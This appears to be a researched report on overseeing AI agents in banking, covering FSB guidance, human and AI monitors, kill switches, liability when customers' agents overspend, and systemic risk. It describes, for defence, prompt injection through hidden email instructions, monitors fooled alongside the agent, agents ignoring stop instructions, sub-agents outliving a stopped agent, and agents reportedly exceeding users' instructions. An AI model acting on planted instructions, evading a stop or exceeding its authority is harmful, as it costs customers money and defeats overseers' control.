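| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from monitoring software | Check the refunds that a second program flags | People miss what the program misses |
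| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Take over when the agent is unsure or a customer is upset | The agent may be wrong without being unsure |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the agent has and set its guardrails | Choose the caps and the kinds of complaint it handles | Too distant to catch a single error |
| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the agent | Withdraw its payment key | Can't recover money already sent |
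| Contestability | Consider appeals against its decisions | Reconsider a refund that the agent refused | Depends on someone complaining |

The FSB suggests human-in-the-loop oversight where accuracy matters more than speed, as in approving a health insurance claim. Such oversight is easiest to justify when decisions are few and hard to reverse. Having a human approve every payment the refund agent makes is hard to justify, because most of the payments are small and customers who are short of money need them quickly.

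Human-on-the-loop oversight takes much less work, but it depends on detecting which cases need a person. The FSB gives the example of a chatbot that alerts staff when it detects frustration in a customer's messages. A customer who receives £400 by mistake may not be frustrated. The same problem limits contestability. Appeals are a good safeguard against unfair refusals but will find few overpayments, because people who wrongly get money have a reason to keep quiet.

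According to the FSB, human-in-command is aimed at highly autonomous AI such as agents. Someone has to decide what the agent may do, and a committee that meets once a month can do this well. But the committee can't notice a fault when it starts, so human-in-command also needs at least a stop control and someone on duty who can use it.

The final guidance also calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune. A bank should not base the approval triggers that the guidance recommends on the amount alone. A £300 refund to the card that a shop charged is easier to correct than a £40 instant transfer to an account the bank has never seen. The refund agent's bank could also require approval when the money would go to a different account, when someone has recently changed the customer's contact details, or when the refund depends on a claim the bank can't check.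 If 2% of the 1,900 smaller requests met one of these conditions, checking them would take about 76 more minutes a day.

### Reviewers who approve too easily

Human approval protects customers only if the reviewer would sometimes refuse. The FSB warns of automation bias, which is relying too much on an automated system, and of "rubber-stamping", which is consistently approving an agent's recommendations without changing them. It says meaningful oversight gives people enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene".

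Some of the clearest evidence on how far to trust human reviewers comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but didn't fully protect them. A double charge is easier to check than a breast scan, so a bank's reviewers may do better.

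People also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images similar to baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If one in 1,000 of the refund agent's decisions is wrong, someone who checks 100 a day will see a wrong one about once every two working weeks.

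Tiredness also makes reviewing harder. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like hand and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. A bank could therefore give each reviewer short shifts, and 3.3 hours of checking is easy to divide among several people.

The FSB advises firms to investigate reviewers who always approve. But if the agent is nearly always right, a careful reviewer should approve nearly everything. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a perfect reviewer who checks 100 refunds a day would approve all of them on about nine days in ten. On those days, the approval record would be the same as that of a reviewer who approved every refund without opening a file.

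Planted errors can test whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. A bank whose agent issues refunds could add five wrong refunds a day to the review queue and have the payment software block them even if a reviewer approves them. A reviewer who misses half of such errors would catch all five only about 3% of the time. The test would take ten minutes of staff time a day. Reviewers would also see errors more often, which may help them stay alert. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, since reviewers soon learn to recognise an obviously fake account number.

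A bank that bases reviewers' pay or targets on how many refunds they clear gives them a reason to approve quickly. The FSB recommends performance measures that reward good oversight decisions. It also recommends that staff who did not design an AI system monitor it after launch, because they will be more objective.

### Using software to monitor software

If people can't check thousands of decisions carefully, software could do more of the checking. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the June draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as a move in this direction, shaped by the limits of human review at scale. The FSB itself suggests that AI-in-the-loop oversight may become warranted as firms use AI for more tasks, and that some monitoring may have to be continuous or done by AI.

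If the refund agent makes two errors a day, and a monitoring program catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct refunds, staff would get about 42 alerts a day. Checking them would take 1.4 hours, instead of the 67 hours needed to check every refund. About one alert in 23 would be a real error, compared with one refund in 1,000 without the program, so reviewers would see errors often enough to expect them.

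This calculation depends on the monitor not making the same mistakes as the agent. If both use the same model, both may read two identical train fares as a double charge. A hostile email could also deceive both. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the monitor only the transactions and the proposed payment, without the customer's message. Many checks don't need a language model. Ordinary code can confirm that the shop charged the customer twice and that the refund would go back to the same account.

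Software also can't take responsibility. The FSB says that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. Someone at the bank therefore has to set the monitor's sensitivity and test it with known errors, as the bank tests its human reviewers. Staff should also check a random sample of the refunds the monitor passed, to find errors it missed.

### What a stop control can and cannot do

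Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). The FSB uses "kill switch" for a range of mechanisms, from complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people.

A gradual handover is often better for customers. The refund agent's bank could first block transfers to other banks, then limit the agent to proposing refunds, then make its access read-only, and finally shut it down. A small rise in errors might justify only the first step, but an agent that has started searching strangers' accounts should lose all access at once.

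The bank has to be able to stop an agent even if the agent doesn't follow an instruction to stop. The model has to interpret that instruction like any other text, and the instruction may arrive in the middle of a task. Cancelling the agent's credentials is more reliable, because the payment and records systems then reject its requests. The bank also has to cancel the credentials of any sub-agents, which could otherwise keep running after the main agent has stopped.

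On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 97 internal emails had pointed to an error before trading opened, but nobody acted on them. During the fault, staff made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Knight had no rehearsed plan for halting the software while staff looked for the cause.

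Delay is also costly at the invented bank. If only payments above £200 need approval, a fault could send out up to £833 a minute, so spending 12 minutes looking for a manager could cost £10,000. The person on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking anyone and without being punished for a false alarm. Some stops should be automatic. For example, once the agent reaches the hourly cap, the payment software could restrict it to proposing payments.

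Stopping an agent can't take back an instant transfer, a sent email or anything a customer has already read. Payments waiting in another system may still go out unless someone cancels them there. If the fault came from a false note in the agent's memory, the note will still be there when the agent restarts.

Stopping the agent also leaves its work undone. If a member of staff needs five minutes to handle a refund request, a day's 2,000 requests would take 167 hours, the work of about 21 full-time staff. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs may hesitate to stop an agent even when it should. The final FSB report also identifies the loss of staff skills as a risk of AI, according to DIGIT. Staff who still handle a few refunds every week will find it easier to take over than those who last handled one two years ago.

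### Planning for the day after

Mills reported in October that Wall Street firms had started preparing for the aftermath of a serious AI failure. A plan for the refund agent could begin with four decisions that are hard to make well in an emergency.

The bank first has to choose the time from which it no longer trusts the agent's work. If it reconciles payments only at night, it may have to recheck a full day's 2,000 refunds, which takes 67 hours at two minutes each. Hourly reconciliation could reduce this to 250 refunds and a little over eight hours, if it can detect the fault. If small, repeated losses passed every check for a month, the review would take much longer.

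The bank must also decide which money to pursue first. It can start by correcting entries in accounts it holds. It should contact other banks about instant transfers at the same time, because recipients may spend the money or move it on. With 500 wrong refunds, staff need a list that shows the amount, the destination and whether the bank is likely to recover the money. The law partly determines which customers must get their money back, but the bank can tell customers what happened before it settles every claim.

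Next, the bank has to keep the evidence. Engineers will want to repair the agent quickly, but they should first copy its instructions, stored notes, tool settings and logs, because replacing the instructions or clearing the memory could make the fault impossible to explain. The bank can't count on reproducing the failure later, since a supplier may withdraw the version of the model that was running.

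Finally, the bank has to decide what would justify a restart. Restoring the agent from an old copy could make it repeat refunds it had already paid, so staff need to reconcile its open cases before turning it back on. The agent could then return to making proposals on live requests, and later pay 100 small refunds a day, as it did when it first launched. The person who approves the restart should not have targets that depend on it.

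While the agent is off, four people working eight hours each could handle about 384 of the 2,000 daily requests, so staff have to decide who gets help first. They could start with customers whose accounts are overdrawn and give the others an estimated wait time. A rehearsal would show whether the four still have the logins and training to do the work.

### What supervisors expect

The FSB's guidance is advisory, and the FSB (2026) said in its press release on the draft that it did not intend to set an international standard or influence firms' choice of technology. It also had not designed the practices for the risks that had recently emerged from the most capable AI models, although it thought some of the practices would help.

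The final report of 15 October has four practices on governance across a firm and eight on managing AI from selection to use. The revisions added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, according to DIGIT. The FSB said it strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, The Express Tribune reports.

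The FSB (2026) published comments from groups that included the American Bankers Association and the Association of German Banks. Another respondent, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks. But GFMA (2026) wanted the guidance to stay proportionate and based on principles, and did not want supervisors to turn its examples into prescriptive rules. The final guidance remains voluntary, which partly addresses this concern.

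Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also chairs the FSB committee responsible for this work. In July she argued for lighter regulation of low-risk AI (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Her position is compatible with closer oversight of high-risk agents, but banks and supervisors may disagree about which agents are low-risk. A bank might classify its refund agent as low-risk because its payments are small, while a supervisor might point out that strangers can send it messages.

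Supervisors may still use the practices to assess compliance with existing obligations, as Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* points out. Those obligations differ between countries, and most of the binding rules are older than AI agents.

| Place | Examples of binding rules | Examples of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Brokers with direct access to markets must have controls that block orders above set limits | 2026 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and two other agencies |
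| United Kingdom | Banks must keep disruption to important services within limits they have set; named senior managers are accountable for their areas | The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk |
| European Union | Financial firms must have tested recovery plans and report major technology incidents; algorithmic traders must be able to cancel all their open orders at once | The European Central Bank's 2025 guide to banks' internal models, which covers machine learning |
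| Singapore | Banks must be able to restore critical systems within four hours and report serious incidents within an hour of discovering them | Guidelines on AI risk that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in November 2025 |

The American guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank therefore can't use it as a ready-made standard for the refund agent, though it may still borrow ideas such as independent testing. Other law still applies to agents. American banks have a general duty to operate safely and soundly, which covers a payment whether a clerk, a script or an agent sends it.

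British rules also focus on the result. If refunds are part of an important service, the bank has to be able to keep disruption within the limit it has set, even if the cause is an agent that staff had to switch off. The regulator doesn't prescribe an hourly cap, but a senior manager who approved an agent with no cap and no trained staff to replace it might struggle to show that she took reasonable steps to prevent a failure.

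The EU's main law on technology failures in finance is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The EU's AI Act is more specific about human oversight, but its strictest duties cover only certain uses, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Systems for these uses must let people guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. An agent that decides on loans could fall under these duties once they take effect, but one that only refunds double charges probably would not.

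The Monetary Authority of Singapore's proposed guidelines explicitly cover AI agents. Its guidelines don't carry the legal penalties that its binding notices do, but the authority can consider a bank's compliance with them when it assesses the bank's risk. The four-hour limit on restoring critical systems is binding, so a bank that uses an agent in a critical system there has to be able to repair the agent, replace it or work without it within that time.

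## Deciding whether to admit customers' own agents, and who pays for a loss

A bank can test its own agent, cap its payments and switch it off. It can't do any of this to a customer's agent, so it has to decide whether to admit it and on what terms. Several of the largest American banks made that decision in the six weeks from 13 October 2026. Most restricted outside agents, told customers they would bear the losses, or did both.

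### The dispute of October 2026

Technology companies have started offering agents that help with personal finance. In September, Meta launched Muse, which can send emails, book travel and, if a customer connects her accounts, advise her about money. The same month, six major banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, 2026).

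On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would not let in just any outside agent. Its chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said JPMorgan was blocking some services that use customers' passwords to let agents move money, an approach he called insecure, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The executives added that customers could be liable if an agent used their credentials to do something they didn't want, and that the bank was working on a safer way for agents to connect.

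In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that major American banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Unnamed sources said some agents had attempted actions that seemed independent of their users' instructions, and some had contacted call centres. In most cases, customers had given the agents their passwords, although most banks require people to log in themselves. The article named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo as banks trying to contain the risk, but did not establish that each had found an agent in an account.

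Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but its spokesperson said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". According to EconoTimes, Reuters said it could not immediately verify the reported detections. A day later, Mills reported that banks wanted customers to know they had seen no rogue agents and no evidence of a hack affecting customers' money.

These statements conflict less than they seem. If "rogue" means an agent that broke in or escaped its user's control, a bank could find thousands of agents using shared passwords and still truthfully say it had seen no rogue ones. The claim that some agents exceeded their instructions is harder to support. A bank can see what an agent does but not what the customer asked for, and Mills's sources said many banks can't tell whether a customer directed the activity. An agent that moves savings at three in the morning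 may have misunderstood the customer, or the customer may have told it to watch for a better interest rate. The report is therefore good evidence that agents were using shared passwords, but weak evidence of how often they exceeded their instructions.

### The terms that followed

Within days, banks began rewriting their agreements with customers. Realtid's *Bankerna* (2026), an article from a Swedish business news site, compares several of them.

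| Bank | Date in 2026 | What the customer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October | All risks and losses if she lets an outside AI into her account, even if it does something she didn't intend |
| Citi | Week of 16 November | The loss even if the AI tool leaks her login details or hackers break into it |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November | Responsibility for actions beyond the agent's authority, and for proving that she has withdrawn its access |

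PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Bank of America warned its customers on 27 October not to give agents their login details.

JPMorgan's terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details. Wells Fargo's terms allow customers to use agents, but make the customer responsible for the results. The bank's summary of the terms, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), warns that requests from an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Wells Fargo also reserves the right to block some tools.

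The most unusual requirement is that customers prove they withdrew an agent's permission. A Wells Fargo customer has to end the agent's access in time, keep evidence that she did, and show it to the bank on request. She remains responsible until the bank has been notified. A spokesperson explained that customers can grant and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove she told the agent to stop and it continues anyway.

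A customer who has shared her password should change it, end any open sessions and notify the bank in writing. With delegated access, the bank could cancel the agent's token itself and would have its own record of when it did so.

### Four ways to treat an outside agent

A bank can block outside agents, let them read data, let them act within limits or give them the same powers as the customer.

| Choice | What the customer gains | What can go wrong | What the bank can detect |
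|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Protection from an agent's mistakes in her account | She loses the agent's help or finds a way around the block | Only agents that it can distinguish from people |
| Read-only access | Advice based on her real balances and spending | The agent leaks her data or gives bad advice | Who reads the data and when, but not what they do with it |
| Delegated access with limits | Help with carrying out particular tasks | The agent does something unwanted within the limits | Every request, including those above the limits |
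| Full access | An agent that can do anything she can | A mistake or theft could empty the account | With a shared password, only unusual behaviour; with a separate token, which requests came from the agent |

A bank can block only the agents it recognises, and it will also block people it mistakes for agents. Suppose the hypothetical bank gets a million logins a day, 1% of them from agents. If its software detects 90% of agent logins and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, it will stop 9,000 agent logins, miss 1,000 and block 9,900 human logins. The bank could ask for a code at each flagged login instead of blocking it, but customers can pass codes on to their agents. An agent that can't use the website may phone the bank instead, so a block needs to cover the call centre too.

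Most banks have chosen read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have used it for years. Muse connects through Plaid and can read a customer's balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details. JPMorgan supports this kind of data sharing, so its policy is less strict than a full "block".

A bank that offers such a connection can record what the customer agreed to. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, a customer selects "Connect" to accept an agreement that describes what information an outside company will receive, how the company may use it and how to end the sharing.

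Read-only access can't move money, but it can expose data. Once a customer connects her accounts, Muse can see her private financial data and send emails. If it also reads messages from strangers, it has the three abilities that Simon Willison warned against combining. A hidden instruction in an email could then make it send her transactions to a thief. The bank would see only an ordinary request for data from Plaid. Meta could reduce this risk by asking the customer to confirm any message that contains financial information, but the bank can't impose that check just by making the token read-only.

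The German bank Scalable Capital chose delegated access with limits. In August 2026, it let customers connect ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their investments, set up savings plans and place trades. Hong reports that customers had to approve each trade and that the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. A manipulated assistant could therefore propose a bad investment but could not send the customer's savings to a thief.

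As with approvals inside a bank, the customer's approval screen should show the investment, quantity and price from the bank's own records, not from the assistant's summary. The customer can still approve a bad investment, as she could without an assistant.

Full access is the most convenient option for a customer, because she doesn't have to predict which permissions her agent will need. An agent usually gets full access when she shares her password. A bank could instead grant full access through a separate token, which would let the bank identify the agent and cut it off. But the agent could still send all her money to the wrong person before anyone cut it off.

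### The case for keeping agents out, and for letting them in

The banks' safety argument is strongest against shared passwords, which make an agent hard to identify, limit or cut off. Dimon also warned that agents may not act properly for their users. He thought AI could not be stopped and called for vigilance instead.

Banks also worry about paying for mistakes they didn't make. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) warned that they might unwittingly take on the risk of agents getting transactions wrong. Suppose 2% of the hypothetical bank's five million customers use agents, and one in a hundred of those agents makes a £500 mistake each year. Refunding all 1,000 mistakes would cost £500,000, which a large bank could easily afford. The loss could be far larger if thieves stole customers' passwords from a company that stores them. If they took £500 from each of the 100,000 customers who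 use agents, the loss would be £50 million.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said banks should support agents that let users "grant, limit, and revoke access", with read-only access as an "interim step", Mills reports. Sacks also called it irresponsible to conflate agents that users have authorised with cyberattacks. A customer who wants help comparing savings accounts isn't attacking her bank, but her permission to log in doesn't cover everything the agent does afterwards. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University whom Realtid quotes, points out that consumers approve goals, not each click.

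Sacks's proposal is closer to the banks' position than the public argument suggests. Several bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground. For investments, Scalable Capital already gives customers much of what Sacks wants. Sacks and the banks disagree mainly about how soon agents should be allowed to move money and who should set the terms.

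Some critics suspect that banks are also protecting cheap deposits. A customer with £10,000 in an account that pays 1% could earn another £300 a year at 4%, but many people never get around to moving their savings. An agent could do it for them. Realtid notes that this could make deposits more expensive for banks. Banks are also building their own agents while locking the door to outside ones, as Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, described it. Citi's new terms on outside agents don't apply to the agents it develops itself.

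A bank has good reasons to trust an agent it can test and stop. A better way to tell whether a bank cares more about safety or deposits than looking at its support for read-only access is to ask whether it would let an agent transfer savings between accounts in the customer's own name. A thief would gain little from such a transfer, but the bank could lose the deposit. Read-only access doesn't put the deposit at risk in the same way, because the agent can recommend a better account but can't move the money there.

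Britain already has this kind of transfer. Since 2022, its competition regulator has required nine large banks to support variable recurring payments between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves an authorised company once and sets limits, such as £200 per payment and £500 a month. The company can then move money without asking each time, and the bank rejects any payment that exceeds the limits. An AI agent could use the same system. Safety alone would not be a convincing reason for an American bank to refuse even transfers like these.

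### Proving whose agent it is and what it may do

When an agent logs in as the customer, the bank has no evidence of what the customer asked it to do. Technology and payment companies are developing protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages, to provide that evidence.

Meta is developing its own, called Poppy, with Sierra, which makes AI for customer service. Poppy covers how a personal agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a company, whether the customer is buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. Meta pointed to Poppy when Hong asked whether Muse could still give financial help if more banks blocked agents. The newsletter writer Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, reports that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design Meta's official way for agents to gain access.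 That would fit JPMorgan's statement that it wants a safer connection, but it doesn't show that any bank will adopt Poppy.

Most such protocols rely on digital signatures. The signer's device holds a private key, a secret number it uses to produce a code for each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the code and that nobody has changed the message since. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses signatures to let a shop check that a request comes from a recognised agent.

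Other protocols record what the customer approved. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, she can sign an intent mandate stating what the agent may buy, such as one pair of headphones for up to £50 by Friday. If she is present when the agent finds a pair, she can instead sign a cart mandate, which covers the exact goods and price. The card network or bank receives a payment mandate showing that an agent was involved. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025, instead gives the shop a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a maximum amount.

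Either method could stop an agent that tries to spend £500 when it has permission to spend only £50. But a signed limit works only if someone compares it with the payment before sending the money. If the shop keeps the mandate on file and nobody checks it, the payment will go through, and the customer can use the mandate only afterwards, as strong evidence that the agent exceeded its limit.

A valid signature leaves important facts unproved. An agent that has read a hidden instruction still signs with its usual key, so confirming its identity doesn't show that its actions are safe. The customer's signature proves that her device was used to approve a message, but she may not have understood it, or a thief may have been holding her unlocked phone. A mandate can't prove that a £48 purchase was the one she wanted. If she withdraws permission, every company that accepts the mandate has to find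 out quickly.

A protocol can show that an agent exceeded its limit, but contracts and the law determine whether the customer, the bank, the shop or the agent's developer bears the loss. An agent that logs in through a browser with a shared password can also bypass the protocol.

### A £50 purchase that becomes £500

Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy one pair of headphones for up to £50. The agent orders ten pairs and pays £500 from her bank account. No thief is involved, and the shop sends what the agent ordered.

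Her easiest remedy may be to return the headphones. In Britain and the EU, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so she might lose only the cost of postage. The United States has no such general right, though many shops accept returns. If the agent had bought something she couldn't return, such as a concert ticket, the payment rules would matter much more.

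| Place | If she shared her password | If the agent had its own access, limited to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | She probably bears the full $500 | The bank should reject the payment; if it doesn't, she has a stronger claim, but the law is unsettled |
| United Kingdom | Probably all or nothing, depending on whether the payment counts as authorised | She should get a refund, and the payment company may have to compensate the bank |
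| European Union | She bears it all if the payment was authorised or she seriously broke the security rules; otherwise up to €50 | Much the same as in the United Kingdom |

Regulation E, the main American rule for bank transfers and debit cards, limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person who made it her card, password or other means of access, unless she had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. Under the rule's official commentary, she is fully liable even if that person exceeds the authority she gave, for example when a relative borrows her card and spends more than she allowed.

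This explains why Wells Fargo's terms concentrate on withdrawing access. It also means that the banks' new terms may often repeat existing law. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, similarly warns in a paper on payments by agents that the usual limits on consumers' liability may not apply when a customer has handed over her payment credentials.

No American court or regulator has decided whether an AI agent counts as a person to whom a customer gave access, according to Realtid. The answer may make little difference to who pays for the headphones her agent bought. A bank could argue that she gave her password to the company that runs the agent, or that she made the payment herself using software. She would probably bear the loss under either argument.

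The case is different if a thief hacks the agent's developer, steals a customer's password and empties her account, because she never gave the thief access. American law also prevents a bank from using a contract to take away a consumer's rights under these rules. Citi's term on hacked tools therefore looks more open to challenge than a term that covers an agent's own mistakes. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both state that their terms apply only as far as the law allows.

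Delegated access would improve the American customer's position, though the law there is unsettled too. If the agent's token allowed $50 and the bank paid $500, she could argue that she never gave the agent authority to pay that much and that the bank failed to apply a limit it knew about. Neither argument would be convincing if she had tapped "approve" on a screen that showed $500.

In Britain, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way she had agreed with her bank. Suppose she gave an AI agent her password and allowed it to spend £50, but it spent more. The bank could argue that entering the password was the agreed way to consent and that the agent appeared to be acting with her permission. She could reply that she had consented only to £50. The bank's record that someone entered the right password does not necessarily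 prove that she authorised the payment.

If the payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day. A customer can lose this protection by deliberately or very carelessly failing to keep her password safe. But under the British rules, she bears none of the loss on most online purchases unless she acted fraudulently. The headphones case would therefore depend mainly on whether the customer had authorised the £500. Britain's separate scheme for refunding scam victims wouldn't help her, because nobody deceived her into paying.

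With delegated access, the agent would send the payment through a company that a regulator allows to initiate payments. If the customer had agreed to £50 and the agent sent £500, her bank would refund the unauthorised £500, and the payment company would have to compensate the bank if the company was responsible. Strong customer authentication rules should also make this mistake less likely. When they require her to approve an online payment, the approval code is tied to the amount and the recipient, so a code for £50 can't approve £500. However, some payments are exempt, and an agent with her password and access to her codes could approve the larger amount itself.

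The EU rules come from the same source, the second Payment Services Directive. A customer can bear up to €50 of an unauthorised payment made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated means of payment, and more if she deliberately or very carelessly broke the security rules. Unlike the British rules, the directive has no general exception for online purchases, so sharing a password is riskier for an EU customer. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a replacement for much of the directive, but it will apply only after a long transition.

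In any of these places, the customer could also claim against the agent's developer, whose terms may exclude such losses. New EU product liability rules, due to take effect on 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so they would not compensate her for an unwanted payment.

In an interview quoted in TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan's global head of merchant services, asked whether an agent could invent a purchase that its user never requested. He said it is not clear who would have to fix that.

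### Whether banks have to open accounts to outside companies

Liability rules determine who pays for a loss after a customer's agent gains access, but whether the bank must offer the agent safe access depends on open-banking rules.

In the United States, a 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that would have required banks to share the data for free with companies that customers authorised. Banks challenged the rule in court. In August 2025, the bureau began reconsidering who may act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for the data. In October 2025, a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule during this reconsideration.

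As long as banks don't have to follow such a rule, access depends largely on contracts between them and companies such as Plaid. In September 2025, JPMorgan and Plaid announced an agreement that included payment for data. Muse could therefore lose a connection over a price dispute even if its security was excellent.

Reviving the 2024 rule would help agents get read-only access but wouldn't give them the power to make payments. The rule covered data, including account details that someone could use to arrange a payment elsewhere, but it didn't require banks to carry out payments for outside companies. The bureau's decision about who counts as a representative could affect agents more, because a narrow definition might exclude their developers even if customers had chosen them.

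British and EU banks have less freedom to refuse. They must let authorised companies read payment accounts and initiate payments when customers ask, and cannot require a contract first. A bank can deny access for good reasons related to fraud or unauthorised use, but it normally has to report the denial to its regulator. It could still block an agent that logs in as the customer, using her password.

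These rules fit agents run by companies better than agents that customers run themselves. Meta could apply for authorisation or connect Muse through a company that already has it. Someone who runs an open-source agent on her own laptop has no company to authorise, so she may be tempted to give the agent her password. She could connect it through an authorised company, but that company would have to decide whether to accept an agent it had never tested.

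### Regulators and the new terms

American regulators have started to look at whether the banks' terms are fair. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed reports that regulators were examining banks' policies on who is liable for agents' actions. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was examining such terms. The scrutiny is at an early stage and doesn't mean that California has found any of the terms unlawful.

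Rohit Chopra, who was director of the CFPB when it issued the open-banking rule, now leads California's Business and Consumer Services Agency. On 31 August, he announced that the agency would investigate whether businesses' use of AI undermined consumer protections, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). None of the banks in this dispute had changed their terms by then. The agency includes the state's financial regulator, but California has less power over JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo than over firms it licenses, because they run national banks, which federal authorities supervise.

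Federal banking agencies have left agentic AI out of their guidance this year, while state attorneys general want Congress to address it, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The courts may act before Congress does. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. A case about a hacked agent could decide whether a bank can make customers bear the losses from a thief's transactions, but it might not settle who pays when an agent buys too many headphones by mistake.

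## Effects on banks and markets when many agents act alike

An hourly cap on payments can limit the invented refund agent's losses in a two-hour fault to £30,000. If 1,000 banks ran the same agent under the same cap and one bad update caused this fault at all of them, they would together lose at most £30 million, which they could easily absorb. A systemic crisis, in which the financial system stops doing basic jobs such as lending and making payments, usually needs losses that cause further losses. For example, when investors sell a stock, its price falls, which gives others a reason to sell. When depositors leave a bank, it may have to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a reason to leave.

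A firm can't detect the risk of many agents acting alike by testing its own agent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) therefore treats a single agent as a model risk, but a large group of agents running on the same model as a risk to financial stability.

### How harm spreads from one firm to others

Agents built on the same model may react alike to the same news. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised this concern on 16 November 2026 about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data.

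A supplier can also fail. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that hundreds of applications may depend on one model, so a single fault can disrupt them all. Backup plans may depend on the same companies. If ten banks plan to switch to the same second supplier, it may not have enough computing capacity for them. Single faults in ordinary software have already caused widespread disruption. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at banks, though no bank collapsed as a result.

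An error can spread further when one agent's output becomes another's input. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined the code of StockAgent, a simulated trading system. Every agent can post on a forum, and the software adds each post, unfiltered, to what the other agents read the next day, so one agent could mislead all the others. In a real market, agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, because one agent's sale lowers the price that the next agent reads.

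Money may leave a bank faster than the bank can raise cash. Banks keep only part of their deposits as cash and lend or invest the rest. An agent can request a transfer in seconds, but a bank may need weeks to sell a group of loans.

The FSB assessed AI's effects on financial stability in 2017 and again in 2024. Its 2024 report identifies four main vulnerabilities: dependence on a few outside suppliers, correlated behaviour in markets, cyberattacks, and weaknesses in models, data and governance. The report has no separate heading for fast withdrawals, although correlated behaviour could cause them. According to the FSB's June 2026 draft, firms appear to have adopted AI faster since the 2024 report.

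### A simulated market of language models

Better models could make a market less stable if they also make traders more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by dividing each agent's trading into two parts. One part responds to the gap between a stock's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other part is everything else, such as reactions to recent price trends or commentary.

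If this second part is independent across agents, it mostly cancels out in a large group. If it is correlated, some of it remains however many agents there are. The variance of the group's average is

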